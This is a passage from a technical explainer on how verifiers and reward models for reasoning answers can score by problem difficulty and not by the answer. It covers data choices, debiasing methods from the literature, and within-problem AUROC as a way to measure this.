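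The experiments nevertheless support Sun and colleagues. They used six language models, two datasets of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and 40,000 comparisons per run. An existing reward model, with random error added, stood in for human annotators. Reward models trained on cross-problem pairs selected better responses from sets of 500 than those trained on same-problem pairs. Since g has no effect on best-of-n selection, the cross-problem pairs must have improved h.

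The gain from cross-problem pairs depended on how different the same-problem responses were. When Sun and colleagues paired the two middle-ranked of ten responses to a problem, same-problem training often produced reward models that barely helped, while cross-problem pairs helped substantially. When they paired the best with the worst, the advantage shrank, but cross-problem pairs did no evident harm. Randomly chosen pairs differed about as little as the middle-ranked ones. A follow-up, *Reviving The Classics* (2025), also found that cross-problem comparisons made learning more efficient in most cases.

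It is less clear that a verifier would benefit from cross-problem pairs. The main argument for them doesn't apply, because a program that compares final answers with a reference result doesn't become less accurate when two answers are of similar quality. The pairs do let a developer use problems that the generator always solves or always fails, but difficulty alone determines the label on those problems. They are more useful for filtering a pooled dataset, because they make scores for different problems comparable.

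### Predictions at every token

By default, the verifier built by Cobbe and colleagues outputs a probability after every token, and training compares each one with the same final label. Cobbe and colleagues describe this as a *value function*, a term from reinforcement learning for a model that predicts the eventual reward from the current position. Here the reward is 1 if the finished answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

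The best possible prediction after t tokens is the probability that the answer will turn out correct, given the problem and those t tokens. Before the first token, the verifier has only the problem, so its best prediction is the solve rate. The final prediction is then the starting prediction plus all the changes along the way:

final prediction = solve rate + sum of later changes

For an ideal verifier, the starting prediction is g and the sum of the changes is h. If the prediction starts at 0.1 on a hard problem and ends at 0.8, the answer added 0.7. A prediction that starts at 0.9 and stays there may mean that the answer contained no surprises, or that the verifier ignored it.

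Cobbe and colleagues illustrate this with five hand-picked answers, coloured by the verifier's prediction at each token. In one correct answer, the prediction starts low and gradually rises. They attribute the low start to the large share of incorrect answers in the training data. In another answer, the prediction falls as the solution goes on, and the verifier classifies it as incorrect after a statement that someone spent 64 dollars, when the total should be 64 + 16 + 8 = 88. These examples show that the score can respond to the answer, but they were hand-picked, so they don't show how often it does. A change in the score also may not reflect the reasoning, since a verifier might lower its prediction just because an answer is getting long.

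Averaging the loss over every token also gives g a larger share of the achievable improvement than a single prediction at the end would. Near the start of an answer, there is almost nothing to learn except the solve rate, while near the end the verifier can learn from the whole solution. By contrast, Cobbe and colleagues suggested that predicting at every token encourages the verifier to judge the reasoning throughout instead of memorising final answers. Their token-level verifier eventually outperformed one that made a single prediction, partly because it overfitted less.

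How the developer combines the predictions also matters. Lambert describes averaging them into one score for the answer. An average keeps all of g but counts late changes less than early ones. If a verifier's predictions drop at a mistake nine tenths of the way through the answer, the drop affects only the last tenth of the predictions, so the average falls a tenth as much as the final prediction.

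### Fitting a problem-only predictor first

Researchers who study shortcuts in language and vision models have tried training one model to use the shortcut and a second to learn what the first leaves unexplained. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) trained one classifier on incomplete input, such as the hypothesis without its premise. They froze it, added its scores to those of a second classifier given the full input, and trained the second so that the sum predicted the label. At test time they used only the second classifier.

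Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) developed nearly the same method at the same time in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. They multiply the two models' probabilities for each label and rescale the results to add up to 1, a method called a *product of experts*. With two labels, this is equivalent to adding log-odds.

For a verifier, the first model would be a baseline that sees only the problem and supplies g. The second model would be trained on the sum, so it would learn h. This split fits correctness labels well because the evidence in an answer adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the solve rate is, so if the first model supplies the solve rate, the second only has to learn the evidence.

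He and colleagues worked out that the second classifier learns nothing from an example if the first gives the correct label a probability of 1, and learns as usual if the first provides no information about the label. On a problem with a solve rate of 0.9, a correct answer initially pushes the second model's score up with a strength of 0.1, and an incorrect answer pushes it down with a strength of 0.9. There are nine times as many correct answers, so the pushes cancel and the problem initially has no net effect on the second model's score.

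This balance depends on the first model predicting the solve rate accurately. Clark and colleagues showed how this can fail by adding an artificial cue to sentence pairs, along with a marker that showed when the cue was unreliable. The first model received only the cue. The second learned to cancel the first model's output whenever the marker showed that the cue was unreliable. On average, it gave the label indicated by the cue a probability of 22.5 percent, while an unbiased model would have given it 33 percent. Similarly, if a problem-only baseline misjudged which problems were hard, the verifier could reduce its loss by correcting the errors, and its score would again contain a problem-level part.

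A baseline can also overfit. If each training problem has only one answer and the baseline memorises that answer's label, the verifier has nothing left to learn. A developer could avoid this by training the baseline and the verifier on different problems.

The results in other fields are mixed. Clark and colleagues tested visual question answering on data where the most common answers to each type of question differed between training and testing. Their first model received only the question type, so this test is their closest to a problem-only baseline. Accuracy was 39.2 percent with ordinary training and 39.9 percent with the product of experts. It rose to 48.7 percent when the second model also learned how much weight to give the first on each example, and to 52.1 percent with a penalty that stopped it from ignoring the first model. But they chose the strength of that penalty using the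 test data, so the last figure is probably somewhat too high.

Both groups usually lost some accuracy on ordinary test data. Clark and colleagues' best version raised the score on a reading-comprehension test with added misleading sentences from 42.5 to 51.8, but lowered the score on the standard test from 80.6 to 75.9. He and colleagues point out that discarding the first model removes information that is useful on data like the training data, and that the method also leaves fewer examples to learn from. A verifier's developer could retain that information by keeping both models and adding g back when pooling answers to different problems.

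He and colleagues also tried a simpler method, deleting every example that the first classifier got right, which substantially lowered accuracy on ordinary test data. In the verifier example with easy and hard problems, this would leave only the incorrect answers to easy problems and the correct answers to hard ones, so difficulty would still predict the labels perfectly, but in the opposite direction.

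Clark and colleagues instead weighted each example by one minus the probability that the first model gave to its true label. If that model accurately predicts each problem's solve rate, the correct and incorrect answers to each problem have equal total weight. At a solve rate of 0.9, for example, the correct answers have a total weight of 0.9 × 0.1 and the incorrect ones 0.1 × 0.9. Weighting was mostly ineffective in their experiments, but those tasks had more than two labels or involved other kinds of shortcut, so the result may not apply to verifiers.

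No published experiment appears to have trained a verifier on what a baseline that sees only the problem fails to explain. The nearest work deals with length bias. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) used a product of experts to train a 7-billion-parameter reward model alongside a smaller one meant to absorb the preference for long responses. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) first fits a model of how reward depends on length, then penalizes correlation between the reward model's scores and the fitted model's predictions. *CoLD* (2025) addresses length bias in models that score the steps of mathematical solutions.

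Length varies between answers to the same problem, so it can distort even a reward model trained on same-problem pairs. The problem's solve rate can affect the loss of a verifier trained pointwise but not the loss on same-problem pairs, which may be why work on reward models has concentrated on length.

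## What changes when several answers are sampled per problem

A verifier trained on one labelled answer per problem can fit its training set perfectly by memorising each problem's label and ignoring the answers. Once the data contain both a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem, a single memorised label must be wrong for one of them.

How often that happens depends on the solve rate s and the number of answers k. All k answers are correct with probability s^k and all are incorrect with probability (1 − s)^k, so:

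P(mixed) = 1 − s^k − (1 − s)^k

In the example with solve rates of 0.9 and 0.1, easy and hard problems have the same chance of getting both correct and incorrect answers. With two answers per problem, that chance is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01, or 18 percent. The table also shows how well a verifier could fit the training labels by memorising either the most common label for each problem or the share of its answers that were correct.

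| Answers per problem | Mixed problems | Best training accuracy from memorising | Lowest training squared error from memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 18% | 91% | 0.045 |
| 4 | 34% | 90% | 0.068 |
| 10 | 65% | 90% | 0.081 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 90% | 0.089 |

Accuracy drops to 91 percent when a second answer is added and barely changes as more are added, because a verifier can get 90 percent right from difficulty alone. The squared error rises towards 0.09, the error a verifier would get by outputting the solve rate. Sampling several answers per problem therefore prevents a perfect fit from memorised labels, but the difficulty shortcut still works as well as before.

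Memorising a problem's label only helps if the verifier sees that problem again. In a single pass through the data, it sees each problem once if there is one answer per problem, and ten times if there are ten. In the example, two answers to the same problem have the same label 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Recognising a problem's difficulty predicts the label more accurately than that, so memorised labels would matter most where difficulty is hard to judge from the text, as with the medical exam problems that Alkiek and colleagues tested.

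### Memorising the final answer

Cobbe and colleagues, who developed the first verifiers for grade-school mathematics, worried about a different kind of memorising. They sampled 100 answers to each of about 7,500 training problems, about 750,000 labelled answers in all, and trained the verifier for one epoch (a single pass through those answers). The verifier was no better than taking a single answer from a fine-tuned model when there were few training problems, but it helped a great deal when there were enough. A verifier with 175 billion parameters needed fewer problems to be useful than one with 6 billion.

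They blamed the failure on what they called overfitting to the correct answer. They thought that on a small dataset, the verifier learns the right result for each training problem faster than it learns what correct reasoning looks like. A verifier that has memorised 72 as the answer to the problem about clips can correctly label all 100 sampled solutions to it by checking only their last lines.

Such a verifier does use the answer. It separates correct from incorrect answers perfectly on its training problems, but what it has learned doesn't help it judge answers to new ones. The table compares this with memorised labels and with judging by difficulty, again using solve rates of 0.9 and 0.1.

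| What the verifier has learned | Training accuracy, 1 answer per problem | Training accuracy, 100 answers per problem | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label of each training problem | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| The correct final answer to each training problem | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| How to recognise easy and hard problems | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Sampling more answers per problem makes it harder to fit the data by memorising labels, but it may make final answers easier to memorise, because a correct answer such as 72 keeps appearing with a label of 1. Training on more problems remedies this. Memorisation of final answers also shows up in an ordinary test as a gap in accuracy between training problems and new ones, while the difficulty shortcut may leave no gap.

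Other experiments by Cobbe and colleagues fit their explanation. Their "solution-level" verifier, which made one prediction at the end of an answer, soon showed signs of overfitting, while the token-level verifier was still improving late in training. They then added dropout, which makes memorising harder by switching off a random 20 percent of the signals in parts of the network at each training step. With dropout, the solution-level verifier did about as well as the token-level verifier without it. The token-level verifier improved only slightly with dropout, in a run that used 300 answers per problem instead of 100.

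None of these experiments tested whether the verifiers relied on difficulty. Dropout wouldn't necessarily discourage that, since difficulty is a simple pattern that holds for new problems too.

Cobbe and colleagues also trained the generator for only two epochs, because its answers became less varied after that. If a generator keeps giving the same answer to a problem, its solve rate on that problem moves towards 0 or 1, so fewer problems have both correct and incorrect labels.

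### Reusing the same answers in many comparisons

Researchers at OpenAI found a related kind of overfitting when they trained the reward model for InstructGPT, an early language model trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes asking people to rank between four and nine answers to each problem, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per problem. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data.

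They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one problem into the same training step and averaging their losses, which Lambert also describes. In a set of nine answers, each answer belongs to eight pairs. If the pairs are shuffled into different training steps, the model adjusts to the same answer up to eight times, whereas with grouping it adjusts once. Grouping also takes less computation, because the model processes each answer only once. Averaging the losses stops a problem with 36 pairs from counting six times as much as a problem with 6.

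This overfitting can't have come from learning which problems are easy, because any part of the score that depends only on the problem cancels when two answers to the same problem are compared. The InstructGPT result therefore shows that reusing answers can cause overfitting even in a single pass through the dataset, but it isn't evidence that reward models ignore the answers.

### Why the solve rate still helps

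Under a pointwise loss, the ideal score for an answer is the same whether the training set has one answer per problem or a hundred. Outputting the solve rate also lowers the error by just as much, so a verifier that can't follow the reasoning will still do best by predicting difficulty.

Sampling several answers per problem gives the verifier a clearer contrast between correct and incorrect answers. Suppose nine of ten answers to a problem are correct, and the verifier gives all ten a score of 0.9. It can't reduce its error further by using anything the ten have in common, including the problem's topic, wording and difficulty. It can only improve by finding something that sets the incorrect one apart. A verifier could learn the same thing from single answers to ten different problems, but those answers would differ in many other ways too.

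To remove all the benefit of predicting a problem's difficulty, a developer has to train on comparisons between answers to the same problem or use equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers for each problem.

In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) tested the effect of training a reward model on comparisons between answers. Their reward model is a small network that takes as input the generator's internal activations at the end of each reasoning step. They sampled 64 answers per training problem and trained one version on every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem, which excluded problems whose answers were all correct or all incorrect. They trained another version on the same pool of answers with pointwise cross-entropy.

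On GSM8K, the pairwise version had a within-problem AUROC of 0.718 and the pointwise version 0.687. When choosing among eight answers, the pairwise version picked a correct one 85.9 percent of the time and the pointwise version 83.9 percent. On the harder problems of MATH-500, the AUROCs were 0.620 and 0.587, but the accuracies differed by less than the variation between training runs. So the pointwise version learned to tell correct answers from incorrect ones almost as well as the pairwise version did, even though its training rewarded predicting difficulty.

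Comparisons don't make up for a model that can't judge the answers. When Li and Zhu replaced the activations with the solution text, read by a small network trained from scratch, the within-problem AUROC on GSM8K was only 0.519.

### Keeping only mixed problems

Many developers use the simpler method of keeping only problems whose sampled answers include both correct and incorrect ones. Shi and Jin did this with 16 answers per problem, and *AgentV-RL* does it with 8.

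This filter leaves each problem with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers only if the developer samples exactly two. In the example, the easy problems it keeps have 71 percent correct answers when four are sampled per problem, 82 percent with eight and 88 percent with sixteen. The hard problems it keeps have the same percentages of incorrect answers. So a verifier trained on the filtered data from sixteen answers per problem could still be right 88 percent of the time by judging difficulty. As the developer samples more answers, the filter keeps more problems but does less to weaken the shortcut.

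The filter has more effect on very easy or very hard problems. If a generator solves a problem 99 percent of the time, there is an 85 percent chance that all sixteen answers are correct and the filter removes the problem. Real datasets can contain many such problems, which may be why filtering helped Heimdall even though it leaves part of the cue in place.

Filtering out problems whose sampled answers are all marked incorrect can also remove some faulty labels. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) found that a widely used program for checking mathematical answers returned "False" when it hit an internal error, and that it couldn't handle some of the equations in their data. If the program can't read a problem's reference result, it marks every answer to that problem incorrect. A verifier could then learn that answers to problems with this kind of result are always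 wrong. Filtering would remove that cue, though Garg and colleagues instead adjusted the program and deleted the examples that caused errors.

One drawback of the filter is that it discards problems. In the example, it removes 66 percent of them when four answers are sampled per problem, 43 percent with eight and 19 percent with sixteen. A developer who paid experts to write those problems might be reluctant to lose so many.

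Filtering also distorts the verifier's probabilities. With four answers per problem, an easy problem with a true solve rate of 0.9 has a solve rate of about 0.71 in the filtered data, and a hard problem with a true rate of 0.1 has about 0.29. A verifier trained on these data will underestimate the chance that an answer is correct on easy problems and overestimate it on hard ones. It also never trains on problems where every sampled answer is wrong, although such problems will come up in use and it should reject all the answers to them.

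### Balancing each problem

If a developer keeps equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers to every problem, the share of correct answers doesn't vary between problems. A verifier then gains nothing from any cue that doesn't depend on the answer, such as the problem's topic, source or difficulty.

Balancing discards most of the data. If nine of ten answers to a problem are correct, it keeps the incorrect answer and one of the correct ones. Across the whole example, it keeps at most about a fifth of the labelled answers, however many the developer samples.

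Clark and colleagues' method can keep all the answers by weighting them so that both labels count equally. But half of what the verifier learns from this problem then depends on the one incorrect answer.

Balancing also distorts the probabilities more than filtering does. When the evidence in an answer favours "correct" by four to one, a verifier trained on balanced data gives it a probability of 0.8 on any problem, instead of 0.97 on an easy one and 0.31 on a hard one. A developer can correct this by adding the log-odds of the solve rate to the verifier's score:

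log-odds of being correct = balanced score + log(s / (1 − s))

For a new problem, s has to come from somewhere, such as a problem-only baseline. Best-of-n selection doesn't need the correction.

A less obvious drawback of balancing is that it gives more weight to correct answers the generator reached by luck on hard problems. Suppose that 2 percent of the answers to every problem reach the right number through faulty reasoning. These make up about 2 of every 90 correct answers on an easy problem, but 2 of every 10 on a hard one. Balancing raises the weight of correct answers to the hard problem from 10 percent to 50 percent, so the weight of the lucky ones rises from 2 percent to 10 percent. The verifier's training then gives much more weight to bad reasoning labeled 1.

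Labelling mistakes can have a similar effect on easy problems. Li and Zhu first labelled about 255,000 answers with fixed rules, then asked a language model to review the answers that the rules had not accepted. The review changed 3.1 percent of all labels, nearly always from incorrect to correct. If the generator solves a problem every time, any answer marked incorrect must be mislabelled, and balancing would give such answers half the problem's weight. They would also make the problem look mixed, so the filter would keep it.

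Developers can reduce these errors by choosing answers more carefully. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes how the developers of AceMath-RM, a reward model for mathematics, compared final answers with reference results, ranked the correct and incorrect answers with an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model, and kept those with high-confidence labels. This should remove some lucky answers, but the selection will also reflect any biases in the existing model's scores. For example, if that model gives long solutions higher scores, the selected correct answers will tend to be long.

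### Why ten answers are not ten independent examples

Sampling 10 answers to each of 1,000 problems gives 10,000 labels, but they carry less information than labels from 10,000 different problems. If the first nine answers to a problem are correct, the tenth probably is too.

Statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*, a formula from survey research, where people in the same household or town tend to give similar answers:

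design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between the labels of two answers to the same problem. It equals the share of label variance that lies between problems, which is 0.64 in the example. With ten answers per problem, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.64 = 6.76. The 10,000 answers therefore estimate the average label about as precisely as 10,000 / 6.76 = 1,479 answers to different problems would. The next table applies the formula to 1,000 problems.

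| Solve rates | ρ | 4 answers each | 10 answers each | 100 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half 0.9, half 0.1 | 0.64 | 1,370 | 1,479 | 1,554 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 2,941 |
| Half 0.6, half 0.4 | 0.04 | 3,571 | 7,353 | 20,161 |

The equivalent number can't exceed the number of problems divided by ρ, however many answers the developer samples. In the first row, that limit is about 1,563.

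The same arithmetic appears in Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, a study of how many answers to use when fine-tuning a generator. For N problems with K answers each, they show that the variance of the average training loss is:

(variance between problems) / N + (variance within problems) / (NK)

Sampling more answers per problem shrinks only the part of the variance that comes from differences between answers to the same problem. Rearranging the formula gives the design effect, with ρ now measured on the loss instead of the label.

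This limits how well the verifier can learn anything that varies from problem to problem, such as difficulty. It is less clear that this limits how well the verifier learns to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, because subtracting the solve rate from each label leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated between answers to the same problem. Ten answers to one problem could therefore be worth nearly ten examples for learning the part of the score that depends on the answer, if they contain different mistakes.

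Garg and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem from an 8-billion-parameter model. Its incorrect answers varied on problems it sometimes solved, but on problems it never solved, it tended to repeat the same incorrect answer. A verifier may therefore learn very little from additional answers to the hardest problems.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, describe a theoretical case in which only the number of problems matters. Their verifier must accept every reference solution to a problem and reject any other line of reasoning. Each training problem comes with all of its few reference solutions and an incorrect example for every possible one-step departure from them.

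Suppose that one of |H| candidate verifiers is perfect. A developer who picks any candidate that makes no mistakes in training then needs this many problems:

(log |H| + log(1/δ)) / ε

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen verifier fails on at most a fraction ε of new problems. For a million candidates, with δ and ε both at 5 percent, the formula gives about 340 problems. The number of examples per problem doesn't appear in the formula because each problem already comes with every relevant example. The guarantee doesn't cover a developer who samples only a few answers, so it doesn't show that one answer per problem is enough.

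### How many answers to sample on a fixed budget

The formula from Amin and colleagues also gives the number of answers per problem that minimises the variance of the average loss on a fixed budget:

K = √((variance within / variance between) × (cost of a problem / cost of an answer))

If the loss varied in the same proportions as the labels in the example, the ratio of the variances would be 0.09 / 0.16. The best number of answers per problem is then 7.5 when a new problem costs 100 times as much as another answer, and 2.4 when it costs ten times as much. When the costs are equal, the best number is below 1, so the developer should use one answer per problem. This roughly matches how developers work, because a person needs some time to write a mathematics problem with a reliable reference result, while a program can sample and label another answer cheaply. If experts had to grade every answer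 by hand, it would be better to use more problems with fewer answers each.

But the formula covers only how precisely the training data estimate a given model's loss, not the risk that the trained model judges answers by the problem's difficulty. A developer worried about this shortcut might want several answers per problem even when one is optimal under the formula, since a problem needs at least two answers to be mixed.

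No published experiment appears to have compared verifiers trained on one answer per problem with verifiers trained on many, using the same total number of labels. The closest results are for slightly different questions.

Amin and colleagues compared generators trained on a fixed budget, using either four different responses to one wording of a task or one response to each of four wordings. The loss on new responses was 1.622 with four responses to one wording, 1.616 with four wordings and clearly different responses, and 1.630 with four wordings and near-identical responses. A single response to a single wording gave 1.691. Seeing different responses helped, and it hardly mattered whether they came with the same wording. However, the four wordings were paraphrases of one task rather than new problems, and a generator has no correctness labels that it could predict from a problem's difficulty.

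Li and Zhu trained reward models on different numbers of problems, with 64 answers to each. Increasing the number of GSM8K problems from 25 to 500 raised the within-problem AUROC from 0.612 to 0.716, and increasing the number of MATH-500 problems from 10 to 125 raised it from 0.528 to 0.596. Adding problems clearly helped the models distinguish between answers, but it also added labels, so the experiment can't show whether 500 problems with 64 answers each are better than 3,200 problems with 10.

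*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) studied test sets built with a fixed annotation budget. It simulated annotators who compare pairs of answers and measured how well a reward model's accuracy on the resulting test set predicts its usefulness. For best-of-n selection, using the same number of comparisons on more answers per problem improved the prediction, though the gains soon faded when the budget was small. For reinforcement learning, it brought no significant advantage.

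### What developers do now

Developers have had no direct comparison to guide them, and they have chosen quite different numbers of answers per problem. The last column of the table is inferred from how each verifier was trained, not from tests of whether the verifier relies on difficulty.

| Verifier or reward model | Answers sampled per problem | Training data | Does predicting difficulty still help in training? |
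|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues, 2021 | 100 | All answers | Yes |
| Shi and Jin, 2025 | 16 | Answers to mixed problems | Yes, but less |
| Garg and colleagues, 2025 | Several | 3,634 pairs from 628 mathematics problems | Yes |
| *AgentV-RL*, 2026 | 8 | Answers to mixed problems | Yes, but less |
| Aletheia, 2026 | 50 | Lists with exactly one correct answer | No |
| Li and Zhu, 2026 | 64 | Pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer | No |

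The pointwise training method changed little in the first years after 2021. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained its outcome-based verifiers for one epoch on answers sampled directly from the generator, without balancing the numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

Presenting answers in pairs isn't enough to remove the shortcut, as the verifier built by Garg and colleagues shows. It reads two answers to the same problem together, writes out its reasoning and rates each answer from 0 to 10. Its reward adds a separate cross-entropy term for each rating, and both answers in a pair may be correct or both incorrect. The verifier can therefore earn a good reward on average by giving low ratings to both answers to a hard problem. Training made it better at recognising pairs in which both answers were wrong, which Garg and colleagues count among its main strengths. That improvement could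 come from closer reading, but better estimates of problem difficulty would also produce it.

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) trains verifiers on lists of two to five programs written by the same model for the same programming problem. Exactly one program in each list passes all the tests, and the verifier earns its reward by naming it, so knowing that the problem is hard doesn't help. But the 50,000 training lists come from only 1,247 problems, about 40 lists for each, so there are far fewer independent examples than lists. To keep memorised solutions from inflating the results, Venkatkrishna and colleagues tested the verifiers on other problems.

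A verifier that writes out its reasoning can also be sampled several times on the same answer. *AgentV-RL* does this during reinforcement learning, rewarding each verdict and comparing the rewards within the group. It discards any group whose verdicts all earn the same reward, because there is nothing to compare.

Sampling several verdicts on one answer can't replace sampling several answers to one problem. Suppose a verifier always rejects every answer to a hard problem. Its verdicts all earn +1 on an incorrect answer and −1 on a correct one. Because the rewards within each group are identical, training discards both groups and never corrects the mistake. When training groups verdicts by answer, problems with both correct and incorrect answers can correct the shortcut only while the verifier's verdicts on the same answer still vary.

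## Measuring whether the score separates answers to the same problem

A verifier's training method shows whether the verifier could gain from judging answers by the problem's difficulty, but not whether it does so. A developer can investigate this without changing the verifier's input, either by comparing the verifier with a baseline that sees only the problem or by checking how the verifier ranks answers to the same problem.

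### Training a fair problem-only baseline

The baseline should be trained with the same pretrained model, loss, records and tuning effort as the verifier, except that its input omits the candidate answers. The best settings may still differ. With ten answers per problem, the baseline receives the same input ten times, so it may overfit sooner than the verifier and need a shorter run.

A weak baseline makes a verifier look better at reading answers than it is. In Kirin's probes of early reasoning on 599 logic problems, the model's confidence in its first 48 tokens predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.515, while a probe on its activations reached 0.758. Much of that 0.243 difference may reflect problem difficulty, which the baseline left out. Problem length and the number of proof steps alone reached 0.686.

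Kirin then generated 1,164 new problems and added six facts about each one to the baseline. The baseline now scored 0.681, the activations alone 0.683, and the two together 0.734. The gain from adding the activations fell to 0.053, with a 95 percent interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

Kirin also corrected the combined probe before this second test. The earlier version had compressed 24,576 activation values together with a handful of other features, which left those features with almost no weight, so the probe scored no better than the activations alone. Comparing two models can therefore mislead even when both receive the right inputs, if one of them can't use them.

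A hand-written list of facts may also miss some cues. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) makes this point about models that predict whether an answer will be false. In its data, the type of problem, such as short-answer or multiple-choice, is a strong hint, and according to the paper, other cues probably remain undiscovered. The paper therefore proposes a way to estimate the total effect of such cues without listing them. A trained problem-only baseline doesn't need a list either, because it can learn any cue in the problem's text.

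When the test set has several answers per problem, the developer can also check how close the baseline comes to the best possible predictor that receives only the problem. No such predictor can have an expected squared error below the within-problem variance, which is 0.09 in the example with solve rates of 0.9 and 0.1. The developer can estimate this limit from k answers per problem by multiplying each problem's share of correct answers by its share of incorrect ones, averaging over problems, and multiplying by k/(k − 1). The last factor corrects for the small number of answers per problem, which would otherwise make the estimate too low.

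If a baseline has an error of 0.15 where the limit is 0.09, it has missed much of the information in the problem, and a verifier could beat it without using the answer. But a verifier whose error on new problems is clearly below the limit must be using the answer.

### Reading the gap

A verifier that clearly beats a good baseline is using information from the answer, but that information could still be about the problem's difficulty. For example, if a generator writes long answers to problems it finds hard, whether or not it gets them right, a verifier could use an answer's length to improve its estimate of the solve rate. It would then beat the baseline without being any better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers to the same problem.

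A small gap is even harder to interpret. A verifier might, for example, check each answer without using the problem's difficulty and be right 90 percent of the time on both easy and hard problems. The table compares this verifier with a perfect problem-only baseline and with a verifier that correctly combines the answer check with the problem's difficulty. The problems again have solve rates of 0.9 and 0.1.

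| What the score uses | Accuracy | Squared error | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty only (the baseline) | 90% | 0.090 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| The answer only | 90% | 0.090 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Both | 90% | 0.055 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The answer-only verifier scores the same as the baseline on the first three measures, although the two have nothing in common. A developer who looked only at the gap would wrongly conclude that this verifier ignores the answer.

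Even the verifier that uses both difficulty and the check has the same accuracy as the baseline, because when the two disagree, either verdict is equally likely to be correct. The extra information affects only measures that use the whole score, such as squared error and pooled AUROC, so a developer should compare the two models on these as well as on accuracy.

### An experiment that removed the answer

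In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) ran a test much like a problem-only baseline. They trained detectors to predict whether a 9-billion-parameter model had answered a factual problem correctly. The detectors used the model's activations, token probabilities and attention patterns (how the model weighs earlier tokens when it processes a later one). Some of these features came from the problem's tokens and others from the answer's.

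To find where the useful information was, they set one group of features to zero and retrained the detector. The table shows AUROCs when the generator answered from memory, with no reference passage. The first column is for new problems from the training datasets, which require combining several facts. The other three datasets were not used in training.

| Features the detector received | Training datasets | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
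|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and answer | 0.839 | 0.924 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| Answer only | 0.837 | 0.920 | 0.818 | 0.882 |
| Problem only | 0.831 | 0.911 | 0.803 | 0.842 |

Liu and colleagues' detector still scored 0.831 without any features from the answer's tokens, keeping 98 percent of the full detector's lead over chance. Most of what it predicts may therefore be available from the problem. Liu and colleagues instead conclude that the evidence about correctness is concentrated in the answer's tokens, because removing those features lowers the detector's score the most.

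Both readings could be partly right, because the two groups of features overlap. A language model's activations at the answer's tokens also depend on the problem that came before them. A detector that receives only these activations can therefore pick up how hard the problem is, so its 0.837 isn't evidence that it judges the answer itself.

The problem-only result is also hard to interpret, because some of the 0.831 may come from the answer. Most features of the problem's tokens can't depend on the answer, since the model processes text from left to right, but the attention features do. For each token in the problem, Liu and colleagues record how much attention it receives from the answer's tokens and how that attention is distributed. These numbers stay in place when the features of the answer's tokens are set to zero, and two of the three networks in the full detector use them. Repeating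 the test without the attention features would show how much of the result depends on the answer.

The difference between 0.839 and 0.831 is also close to the smallest that a test set of about 1,500 problems can detect. On the same test set, a difference of 0.007 between two other versions of the detector had a 95 percent interval from 0.000 to 0.014. The drop on TriviaQA is larger, at 0.032.

A more basic limitation is that the generator gave only one answer to each problem. It also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token and so normally gives the same answer every time. Every solve rate is therefore 0 or 1, and the problem in principle determines the label. The experiment can measure how much the answer's features add to predictions across problems, but it can't test whether the detector could tell a correct answer from an incorrect one to the same problem.

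### Comparing answers to the same problem

Within-problem AUROC directly measures how well the score separates correct from incorrect answers to the same problem. For a single problem, it is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher, with ties counted as half.

For example, suppose a verifier gives two correct answers scores of 0.93 and 0.90, and three incorrect answers scores of 0.91, 0.90 and 0.85. The correct answer with 0.93 scores higher than all three incorrect ones. The correct answer with 0.90 scores higher than one, ties with one and scores lower than one. Counting the tie as half, the correct answer scores higher in 4.5 of the 6 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75.

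A verifier that ignores the answer gets exactly 0.5, but a verifier can also get close to 0.5 if its scores depend on something in the answer that is unrelated to correctness, such as the number of commas. A developer can distinguish these cases by checking how much the scores vary among answers to the same problem. A result well above 0.5 shows that the verifier uses something in the answer that correlates with correctness, but this could be the answer's length rather than its reasoning.

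Two common ways to average over problems are to weight every problem equally or to weight every pair of correct and incorrect answers equally. With 512 answers per problem, a problem with 256 correct and 256 incorrect answers has 65,536 pairs, while a problem with a single incorrect answer has 511. If every pair counts equally, the first problem has about 128 times as much influence as the second.

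Whether problems or pairs get equal weight can change the conclusion. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* reports both averages for the logit gap, a confidence score computed from the generator's token-level outputs. Across five generators, the average was 0.615 with equal weight per problem and 0.583 with equal weight per pair. For one of them, a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, the figures were 0.568 and 0.498, so the score looked slightly useful on the first average and useless on the second.

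Weighting each problem equally is closer to best-of-n selection, which makes one choice per problem. But it is more sensitive to labelling mistakes. If a generator always solves a problem and one of its answers is mislabelled as incorrect, the problem's AUROC depends only on where that answer's score ranks among the others.

### How pooled AUROC hides a weak result

Pooled AUROC covers every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer in the test set, so it is a weighted average of two figures:

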